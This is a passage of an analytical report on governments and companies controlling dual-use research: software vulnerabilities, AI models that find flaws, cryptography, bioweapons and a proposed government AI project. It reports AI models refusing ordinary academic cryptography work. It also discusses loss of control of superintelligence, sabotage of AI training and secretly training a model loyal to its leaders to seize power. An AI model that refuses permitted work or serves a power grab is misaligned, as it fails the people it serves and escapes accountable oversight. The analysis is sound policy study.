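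A government that keeps a software flaw secret loses exclusive control of it if somebody else finds the same flaw. A 2017 RAND Corporation study of about 200 flaws and the programs that exploit them estimated that outsiders discover about 6 per cent of a secret stockpile in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, also in 2017, used flaws that researchers had reported to software makers and estimated 15 to 20 per cent. The two samples differ, and perhaps neither represents the flaws that governments hold. The rate matters because a government that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone who finds it independently.

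The United States weighs these risks in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that finds or buys a zero-day submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies then have five working days to declare an interest in it. A board with members from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments decides whether to tell the maker, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote. It considers how widely the product is used, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful the flaw is for spying. Each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

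The government published these rules in 2017, but agreements with sellers or foreign partners can keep a flaw out of the normal process. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The government later reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, ten of which it had considered before, but it did not report how many it had kept. The privacy researcher Soghoian argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the process favours secrecy.

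A software flaw that a government keeps secret can cause widespread harm if others learn how to exploit it. The NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, but an unknown group obtained the agency's tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many users had not installed it. In May, attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry program, which disabled computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

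### China's reporting rule

Since September 2021, China has legally required companies that supply software or network equipment there to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Researchers normally may not publish details before a fix is available, and they may not share undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. Private researchers still do the research, but the state controls much of the timing of publication and gets early access to the findings without paying.

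In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud computing company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used across the internet, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry heard about the flaw only later, and suspended a partnership with the company for six months for failing to report it promptly.

It is less certain how Chinese spies use the reports. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports to the ministry could reach part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft noticed in 2022 that hackers based in China were using more zero-days, and thought the rule was a likely reason. But the timing is only suggestive, because the security company Mandiant counted 80 zero-days in use worldwide in 2021, more than twice the previous record, and the rule was in force for only the last four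 months of that year.

The American and Chinese methods both leave research with private experts, as one would expect from Johansen and Kruck's trade-off when those experts are hard to replace. However, the Chinese state has a much stronger claim on what the experts find than the American state does.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Some AI models can now find software flaws on their own, so the company that owns a model must decide who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release and limited access to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It named 12 of them. Most users were looking for weaknesses in their own systems.

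Anthropic, rather than the government, met all three tests for this model by doing the research, deciding what to publish and choosing the users. One of Axios's sources said that the NSA was among the unnamed organisations, even though the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The agency apparently needed a private company's permission to use a tool for work central to its mission.

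OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability. It planned a broad release but initially limited the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such limits give defenders a head start until other developers, including those of open-weight models, catch up.

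Governments can also override a company's choice of users. In 2026 the United States placed export controls on Mythos, the first it had applied directly to an AI model. Allies lost access, even Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

### The NSA and AI research on encryption

By late 2026, AI companies were finding weaknesses in encryption itself, which brought their research close to the NSA's work. The agency then reportedly asked for a pause, but that request, unlike much else that followed, is not on the public record.

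On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two new post-quantum encryption standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic said the work posed no practical danger, but that the company was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Two days later the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. In an announcement quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the agency revealed that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".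 Eight technology companies endorsed the faster transition, and British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the government promptly and restricted access to the findings. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and have no connection with Anthropic's lattice research. Both companies plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Their statement does not mention a pause, and it describes their testing of models' cryptographic abilities as ongoing.

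The White House promoted this statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe the two statements as a coordinated effort to calm the public after a week of mixed messages.

All the information about a pause comes from unnamed sources. The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had made its request several weeks earlier, before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, according to Faisal. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He says it is unclear whether every company agreed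 to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering broad restrictions on AI research in cryptography (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Under the restrictions Faisal (2026) describes in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, people doing sensitive work would need security clearances, the agency would see important findings first, and commercial users of AI would be less able to look for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November. If that is right, Anthropic published its lattice research at the end of November despite the hold.

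The NSA issued its denial on 8 December, according to Barrett. Several news organisations had reported the request, but they may have shared some sources. The disagreement could also be about wording, if officials regard a request that companies accept as cooperation.

If the reports are accurate, fear of a rival pushed the government towards control. Companies would still do the research, but the NSA would influence who could take part and would see the results first. It would have more power over this part of cryptography than at any time since the 1970s. Its deputy director had already said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" on the commercial market, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

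University researchers may also be affected. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that AI models were refusing to help some of his fellow cryptographers with ordinary academic work that the models would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic announced new limits on such uses on or shortly before 8 December. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that the restrictions could give the NSA the control over academic research that it failed to get in earlier decades.

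### Whether slowing the research would work

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that AI gives those experts a new way to find weaknesses and design stronger systems. Goldwasser welcomes cooperation between companies, security agencies and academics, and thinks researchers should keep a dangerous discovery quiet while others assess and repair the damage. But she doubts that any country or small group of laboratories can contain mathematical discoveries.

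Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but others with different interests agree with her. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), written for a technology think tank, warns that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans and their government more exposed. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports similar objections from large companies and independent experts. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the view that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

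The history of public-key cryptography supports this view, since academics found the same methods within a few years despite GCHQ's secrecy. But a delay of a few years could still be useful, because a weakness is worth much less once people have replaced the systems it affects, and the American government now aims to finish replacing its own by 2030. A short pause could protect some secrets in the meantime if rivals are well behind, but it would mostly delay the defenders if rivals are close.

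The AI companies' research may also be easier to control than the cryptography of the 1970s. It depends on expensive models and large data centres, which a government can find and regulate, whereas Diffie and Hellman needed little equipment. But its results are as easy to copy as any other mathematics, so officials worry about theft as well as independent discovery.

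## Biological research

Biology, like cryptography, has many civilian users and does not need a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge. Even so, both superpowers ran secret biological weapons programmes during the Cold War. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and about two years later the Soviet Union decided to greatly expand its own.

### Two Cold War programmes

The US Army set up its programme at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in 1943. It wanted to develop defences and to be able to respond "in kind" to a biological attack, according to the Military Health System's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick* (2015). George Merck, who oversaw the wartime work, reported in 1946 that about 3,900 people worked on the programme at its peak, nearly all of them in the armed forces. The Army still relied on outside expertise. In a dissertation on Fort Detrick, Vogel describes how prominent civilian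 microbiologists organised the wartime research and kept their influence with the military into the Cold War.

President Nixon ended the programme on 25 November 1969. Accounts differ on the state it was in by then. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort. LAist reports that its funding had been falling during the 1960s, and that the public was angry about defoliants in Vietnam and about 3,000 sheep found dead near an Army test site in Utah. Both accounts could be right, since the weapons could have started to work while support for funding them was declining.

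The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the White House, made a strategic argument for giving up biological weapons. He said that because the United States already had nuclear weapons, it had little to gain from perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy.

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of it at the end of 1971. In April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and microbiology business but answered to the military's General Staff. Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health together had 40 to 50 facilities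 and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director for science, said that about 70,000 scientists and technicians worked on biological weapons across the Soviet Union. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports his estimate that some 40,000 worked for Biopreparat, of whom about 9,000 were scientists and engineers, and roughly 15,000 worked at military institutes. These are one defector's figures, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* also describes the programme as by far the largest ever. The civilian front hid the programme's scale well. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first defector from Biopreparat revealed in 1989 that the effort was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

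### Why the same rivalry led to opposite choices

The Soviet documents are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, relies mostly on former Biopreparat scientists, who were not cleared to know how leaders made the decision. His explanation is therefore partly informed guesswork.

Fear of the United States partly motivated the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet General Staff believed the Americans were ahead in the arms race and tried to match most new American military technology. Soviet officials also seem to have doubted that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was genuine. The leader of a Soviet delegation that visited the former American weapons buildings in August 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. Security officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still doing offensive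 research.

The US government had encouraged this belief. Leitenberg reports that the FBI and the Army used a double agent to feed the Soviets false information about American weapons research. After November 1969 the agent told them that a secret offensive programme was continuing, and the deception lasted until mid-1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that it had not affected the decision to expand.

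The Soviet Union had a second rival in China. Their troops had fought on the shared border in 1969, and many of the scientists who spoke to Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought China was the intended target of the weapons. The bombers that would have carried them could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska.

Rivalry alone might not have been enough to keep the Soviet biological weapons programme going. In the late 1960s some Soviet officers saw little use for germs when they had nuclear weapons, which was close to the American view. According to one Biopreparat scientist, the military considered ending the programme. A campaign by Soviet biologists seems to have changed the outcome. Their field had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money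 to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay for one weapon but not for ten drugs, and Zilinskas calls this approach "playing the military card".

American biologists did not need to appeal to the military, since they could get money from civilian agencies and later from investors. Rivalry made the Soviet military willing to listen to biologists, but if Zilinskas is right, the Soviet programme also grew partly because no other patron was rich enough to rebuild the science.

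The treaty did little to stop them. Leitenberg notes that American and Soviet negotiators had removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. The treaty did make secrecy more important to the Soviet Union, because its weapons work was now illegal.

Some of that secrecy outlasted the Cold War. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it, but the officers who ran it kept their jobs. Russia agreed that year to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, then let the talks on access fail. Biopreparat's laboratories opened up and turned to civilian work with American and European help, but three military institutes were still closed to outsiders in 2014. They stayed closed through the years when Mearsheimer sees no great-power competition, so their secrecy was probably due more to the officers'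 interests than to such competition.

### Molecular biology stays open

Most biology developed differently from the weapons programmes. In 1974 American scientists called for a voluntary halt to some recombinant DNA experiments because they feared accidents. At the Asilomar conference in California the next year, they agreed on safety rules and ended the halt. Leung notes that deliberate misuse was not on the conference's agenda. Like Szilard and his colleagues, these scientists regulated themselves before the government did, but they restricted experiments rather than publication.

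In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the recombinant DNA research it funded. In 1978 members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate such research. None passed, partly because scientists lobbied against the bills and said their own earlier warnings had overstated the risks.

Commerce then changed the field more than security did. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium, and Congress let universities patent discoveries they made with federal money. By then investors had put $600 million into small genetic engineering firms. The industry's worldwide revenue grew from $8 billion in 1993 to $20 billion in 1999.

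Firms had their own reasons for secrecy. In a 1990s survey, 56 per cent of biotechnology companies said that university research they supported had produced results that stayed confidential to protect their commercial value. Publicly funded scientists pushed for openness. In 1996 the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all human DNA, adopted a rule that large sequencing centres should make their data freely available.

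Even the Soviet government did not restrict the new biology to weapons research. In 1974, three years after a secret order started the military work, it issued another order to promote the same techniques in medicine, farming and industry.

### Biodefence after 2001

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, letters containing anthrax sent to American news offices and two senators killed five people. Federal spending on biodefence rose from $685 million in 2001 to more than $8 billion in 2009. NIH's share grew from $53 million in 2001 to $1.9 billion in 2007. It paid for regional research centres and for laboratories that could handle the most dangerous germs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 1,362 registered laboratories at the second-highest safety level in 2008, up from 415 in 2004.

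Congress also tightened control over dangerous germs and toxins. Since 1996 a federal programme had regulated shipments of those on an official list. New laws in 2001 and 2002 barred certain people from possessing them and made laboratories register. The government gained more control over access, but it also paid many more outside scientists to do the research and did not take general control of publication.

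These changes were a response to terrorism, not to a rival state. A government monopoly would not have removed the danger either. The FBI concluded that the sender of the letters was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the government's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, who died before he could stand trial.

Tucker warns that secret defensive research can look offensive to other countries. Giving the work to universities and companies instead can also cause suspicion. According to Zilinskas, Soviet advocates of biological weapons probably argued that the United States had moved its offensive research there, and a similar claim persists in Putin's Russia. Inspections might settle such doubts, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no system for them.

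### The H5N1 dispute

In 2011 a Dutch team and an American team submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. The board, which the government had set up in 2005 to advise on dual-use biology, had no power to regulate. It unanimously recommended against publishing the papers in full.

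Many scientists objected that the board was restricting their freedom. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting concluded that limiting access to the findings was neither possible nor desirable. The next month the board recommended publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. The Dutch government used a stronger power, requiring the Dutch team to obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper to an American journal. It then granted the licence.

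The dispute led the United States to adopt a policy in 2012 for federally funded research on 15 listed germs and toxins. Researchers had to assess the risks of certain experiments and might have to limit how they reported the results. In 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review. Critics quoted by Reason (2025) complain that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

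All these rules depended on federal money. In 2010 the advisory board had recommended extending oversight to private research, but the 2012 policy left out laboratories that received no federal funds.

### American rules from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the earlier policies into one. On 5 May 2025, the day before the combined policy took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. He also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a germ or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. He asked for a plan to govern research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

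The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. It is dated 20 July and was made public on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The new policy divides risky research into several groups:

- **Dangerous gain-of-function research** can get no federal money.
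- **Research that might become dangerous in this way** can get money only after a single national review body has assessed it. Reviews should normally take up to 90 days, or 30 if the work is urgent for public health, farming or national security.
- **Research in a "country of concern"**, or abroad with institutions or people on an official list, can get no federal money.
- **Other risky research abroad** can get money if the funding agency is satisfied with local safety oversight.

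A laboratory that breaks the rules may lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to list the foreign institutions and people of concern. The 2025 suspension continues until the new system is in place.

The ban on dangerous experiments looks like a safety measure, because it applies equally to American universities and to the government's own laboratories. A government that wanted a monopoly would have kept this research for itself. The rule on countries of concern, however, bars federal funding for any life sciences research in those countries, of which the 2025 order had named China and Iran as examples. Rivalry can explain this rule but safety cannot, since even a harmless plant study would lose its funding because of where it takes place.

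Safety concerns and national rivalry are sometimes harder to separate. Reason magazine reports that NIH continued to fund gain-of-function research on coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China during the 2014 pause, although NIH officials have disputed that description. An American politician could object to such funding because the work was dangerous, because the laboratory was Chinese, or both.

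The government's power over private research is still weak. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report risky research funded by others. Those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and the policy says that stopping all such research would need a new law. On publication, the policy suggests that journals consider stricter reviews, while agencies can require precautions about sensitive information as a condition of funding. Research done only on computers is exempt unless it involves a listed foreign party.

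Some infectious disease and biosafety experts fear that the US ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). If they are right, the United States has given up knowledge that rivals may still pursue, which would be hard to explain by security competition alone.

### The contest with China

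American officials also treat ordinary biotechnology as a field they could lose to China. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, warned that China could overtake the United States. The commission asked for at least $15 billion of public money over five years, largely to attract more private investment. It also wanted simpler regulation and limits on Chinese access to American biological data. These proposals are much closer to the partnership between agencies and firms that Weiss describes than to the Manhattan Project.

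In December 2025 President Trump signed the Biosecure Act, the main law so far. It restricts purchases by limiting federal dealings with biotechnology companies that officials consider a security risk. The White House budget office will list these companies, which can include those with links to the Chinese military, as ORF Middle East explains.

China has gone further in controlling its citizens' genetic samples and data. Under rules from 2019, foreign organisations may not collect these samples themselves. They must work with a Chinese partner and usually need official approval, and the government can review transfers of data abroad for security risks. More detailed rules followed in 2023. Rivalry only partly explains these controls, because the first ones date from 1998, when, by Mearsheimer's account, there was little great-power competition.

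The United States now has similar limits. In April 2025 NIH closed its restricted databases to institutions in China and several other countries, and a Justice Department rule began to limit bulk transfers of Americans' genetic data. The United States and China had both taken part in the Human Genome Project, which required its data to be released freely.

ORF Middle East argues that treating biotechnology as a security matter will divide researchers, slow data sharing in health emergencies and push some experiments into places with less oversight. These effects are plausible, but the article gives little evidence of how large they are.

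### Biology by the three tests

| | Who performs the research | Who decides on publication | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons programme, 1943–69 | Army, with civilian scientists | Government | Government |
| Soviet weapons programme | State | State | State |
| Most US molecular biology since 1975 | Universities and firms | Scientists and firms | Mostly scientists and patent owners |
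| Listed germs in the US since 2001 | Government, universities and firms | Mostly scientists, with conditions on federal money | Government, through registration |
| Human genetic data in China | Chinese organisations, some with foreign partners | Researchers, within state rules | Government |

States came close to a full monopoly only in their weapons programmes. The Soviet programme is the clearer case, but nearly all Soviet scientists worked for the state anyway.

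The rest of biology lacks the conditions that helped governments control nuclear research. Many dangerous germs occur in nature, and a small laboratory can grow them. Firms sell to hospitals, drug makers and farmers as well as to governments. By 2013 an estimated 3,000 to 4,000 people worldwide were doing biology outside traditional institutions, some in community laboratories. Governments can still limit who holds listed germs or national databases, and American and Chinese control has grown most in these two areas.

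## The argument over a government-run AI project

Several people have proposed or predicted a Manhattan Project for AI. Many of their critics agree that rivalry with China will draw the American government further into AI research. The two sides disagree about whether the government has to run the research itself, and whether trying to would make the country safer.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person. The forecast appears in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

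Aschenbrenner begins his argument with military power. He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which could design new weapons and break into enemy networks. He thinks a lead of a few months might then decide a war, and that the existing American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

Aschenbrenner then argues that companies cannot keep such a technology from China. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the model. He thinks only the government could stop a determined Chinese effort, by vetting and monitoring researchers, making them work in secure rooms and guarding the data centres. He considers this reason enough for a government project, and thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies could well trigger one. He also doubts that officials would leave a chief executive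 in command of the country's most powerful weapon.

A government-run AI project could stop short of literal nationalisation. The leading companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers might move to a secure site. Companies could later sell civilian versions, as Boeing sold airliners after building bombers. By the three tests, company staff might still perform the research, but the government would control publication and access.

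The argument supports secrecy better than it supports a merger, because a government that fears theft could impose vetting and secure rooms on several separate companies. The forecast is also vague enough that a large defence contract might count as "some form" of project. Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI that hacks critical systems by itself, to change minds in Washington. AI models can now find serious software flaws and weaknesses in encryption, but so far officials have restricted access and, reportedly, research, and have not merged the companies.

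In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made a similar project its leading recommendation. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. The proposal is less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating, which gives orders priority over others. The recommendation does not mention state laboratories or public ownership.

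The commissioners were still promoting the idea the following February. Axios (2025) reported that by then politicians in both parties wanted to outcompete China, but the Trump administration and Congress preferred to interfere little with the industry.

### Soft nationalisation

The main alternative forecast is soft nationalisation, in which the government gains control over private AI companies through many partial measures, without owning them. It could station officials inside companies, require permission for large training runs and security clearances for researchers, classify some findings, or take board seats. It would add measures as its fears grew, and take over a company only as a last resort.

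Some people think an outright government takeover of the frontier AI laboratories would be too difficult and mostly unnecessary. Some of the laboratories belong to much larger companies that have built their business plans around AI. Seizing them would provoke lawsuits and anger shareholders. It would also remove the competition that many American officials credit for their country's lead. If Johansen and Kruck are right about the competence–control trade-off, the government would also lose expertise, and it might gain little control beyond what regulation could provide.

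This forecast is too broad. It treats a duty to report training runs and a majority shareholding as steps in one process, although most industries face inspections without being considered nationalised. The three tests distinguish such measures better. A reporting duty leaves every decision with the company, whereas compulsory review of research papers would give the government control of publication.

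Another reply to Aschenbrenner is that his premises would also justify government control of electricity, steel and computers, which are all essential to modern armies but come mostly from private firms. An air force keeps the design of a stealth bomber secret, but it does not need to hide the power station that supplies the factory that builds it. If AI is a general input of this kind, a government can protect AI's military uses by controlling only what is added at the end, such as the data and tools that adapt a model to a weapon.

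Ding and Dafoe's comparison of AI to electricity supports the same conclusion. But the comparison fails if a model can do dangerous work with little adaptation. Models that find software flaws fit it only partly, because companies develop them as general products but then have to limit who can use their hacking abilities.

### The nuclear conditions applied to AI

A nuclear monopoly was feasible because the technology required scarce materials and large plants, and because it had a single customer and no early market. AI meets the physical conditions much better than the commercial ones.

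Advanced computer chips are the scarce material in AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare them to uranium because computing power largely determines how capable a model is. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the supply of chips even more concentrated than that of nuclear goods. Each dual-use item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain are carried out by only one to three companies. However, Taiwan is central to chip production, and private companies already own vast numbers of chips. The American government would therefore have to take charge of an existing international trade, whereas in 1946 it could reserve a new material for itself.

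Frontier AI also needs large facilities. Belfield expects the biggest training run in 2030 to use about five gigawatts, comparable to the output of a very large nuclear power station, and satellites can find a site of that size. Stopping trained models from spreading is harder, because a thief who copies a model's weights does not have to train it again, whereas a country that steals plans for a bomb still has to make the plutonium.

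The commercial conditions do not hold, because AI companies sell to businesses and the public, and private investors paid for the work long before officials discussed a takeover. A company that disliked the government's terms would have other customers. But Belfield expects the cost of a frontier training run to rise from $10–100 million in 2024 to $10–100 billion within a decade, with the data centre costing roughly ten times as much again. If those costs outgrew what private investors would fund, AI might come to resemble early aerospace, where firms depended on government money.

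These differences make regulation of AI look more practical than ownership. A government can probably find the largest projects and restrict their supplies, but to own them it would have to buy or seize businesses with millions of users.

### Sabotage by rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues object to the commission's plan because of how China would respond. They call it a "monopoly strategy", since it would aim for a lead so large that no other country could resist American power. China would have reason to stop such a project, because a superintelligence under American control would leave China at America's mercy, and one that escaped control would endanger everyone.

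Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the principle that nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. A rival could begin by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupt a model's training or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centre itself. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

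The example of China's nuclear programme can support the opposite conclusion, that a government may fear a rival's project and still decide that sabotage is too dangerous. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling the programme, but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the standoff already exists and could be stable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are less sure. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to watch progress and interfere. This may be possible while training needs many thousands of chips, but methods could change. It is also unclear what would justify an attack. A missile launch is a distinct event, whereas AI improves gradually and outsiders often misjudge it. Hendrycks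 and colleagues list setting such thresholds among the problems with no lasting technical fix.

The danger to China might also be smaller than both sides of this argument assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, China's reasons for attacking an American project are weaker, but so are the United States' reasons for building one.

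The threat of sabotage does not depend much on who owns the laboratory. A private company close to superintelligence would frighten China too, especially if China expected the American government to take the results. A declared national project would be a clearer provocation, but Hendrycks and colleagues' objection applies to any bid for dominance, public or private.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, then China has as much to fear from an American project as the United States has from a Chinese one. The American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the results, and if they cannot, China may attack before the project is complete.

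Success would bring other dangers. A country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. A project meant to defend democracy could also end it, because the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with a game. If both countries hold back, each scores 10, and if both race, each scores 1. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Each country therefore does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does.

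With these scores, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. But the scores are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the country should hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do so.

Another of their examples shows why a government might race despite knowing the risk. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, even though losing control could kill everyone. An agreement would stop it only if inspections brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent.

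Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. That is doubtful if companies reach superintelligence by improving products they already sell. Inspectors would then struggle to tell military technology from civilian technology, the same problem that made the anti-satellite talks fail.

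Barnett and Scher also oppose an American national project. They say it would need to keep its lead, overcome technical limits, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and avoid war, terrorist access, loss of control and a seizure of power at home. Even if each of these seven tasks had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the project would have slightly less than an even chance of achieving them all. Barnett and Scher consider lightly regulated companies extremely unsafe too, and want governments to build the means to jointly halt AI development.

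Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, a crash programme in the United States could start the race that its supporters want to win.

### One project or several

Even a government determined to beat China would have to decide whether to combine its AI companies into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) assesses how doing so would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

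As the race models suggest, either a merger or a common rule could reduce racing between Western companies. But competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies examine one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead over China and allow more time for caution later. However, China might pool its own chips, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to slow down.

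The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from intelligence agencies, but rivals would try harder to break in, and perhaps sooner. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.

Forethought's main worry is that the leaders of a single project could use its best model to seize power. They could keep the model for themselves and secretly train it to be loyal to them. When several companies compete, each has a reason to sell its best models, and each employs experts who could notice wrongdoing at the others.

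Aschenbrenner argues that private control of AI is more dangerous than government control. Courts, elected officials and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military, he says, while special governance arrangements at AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also notes that a chief executive could stage a coup without the staff's help, because AI would by then do most of their work. But a government project could carry the same risk, because AI might replace the people he relies on to refuse illegal orders.

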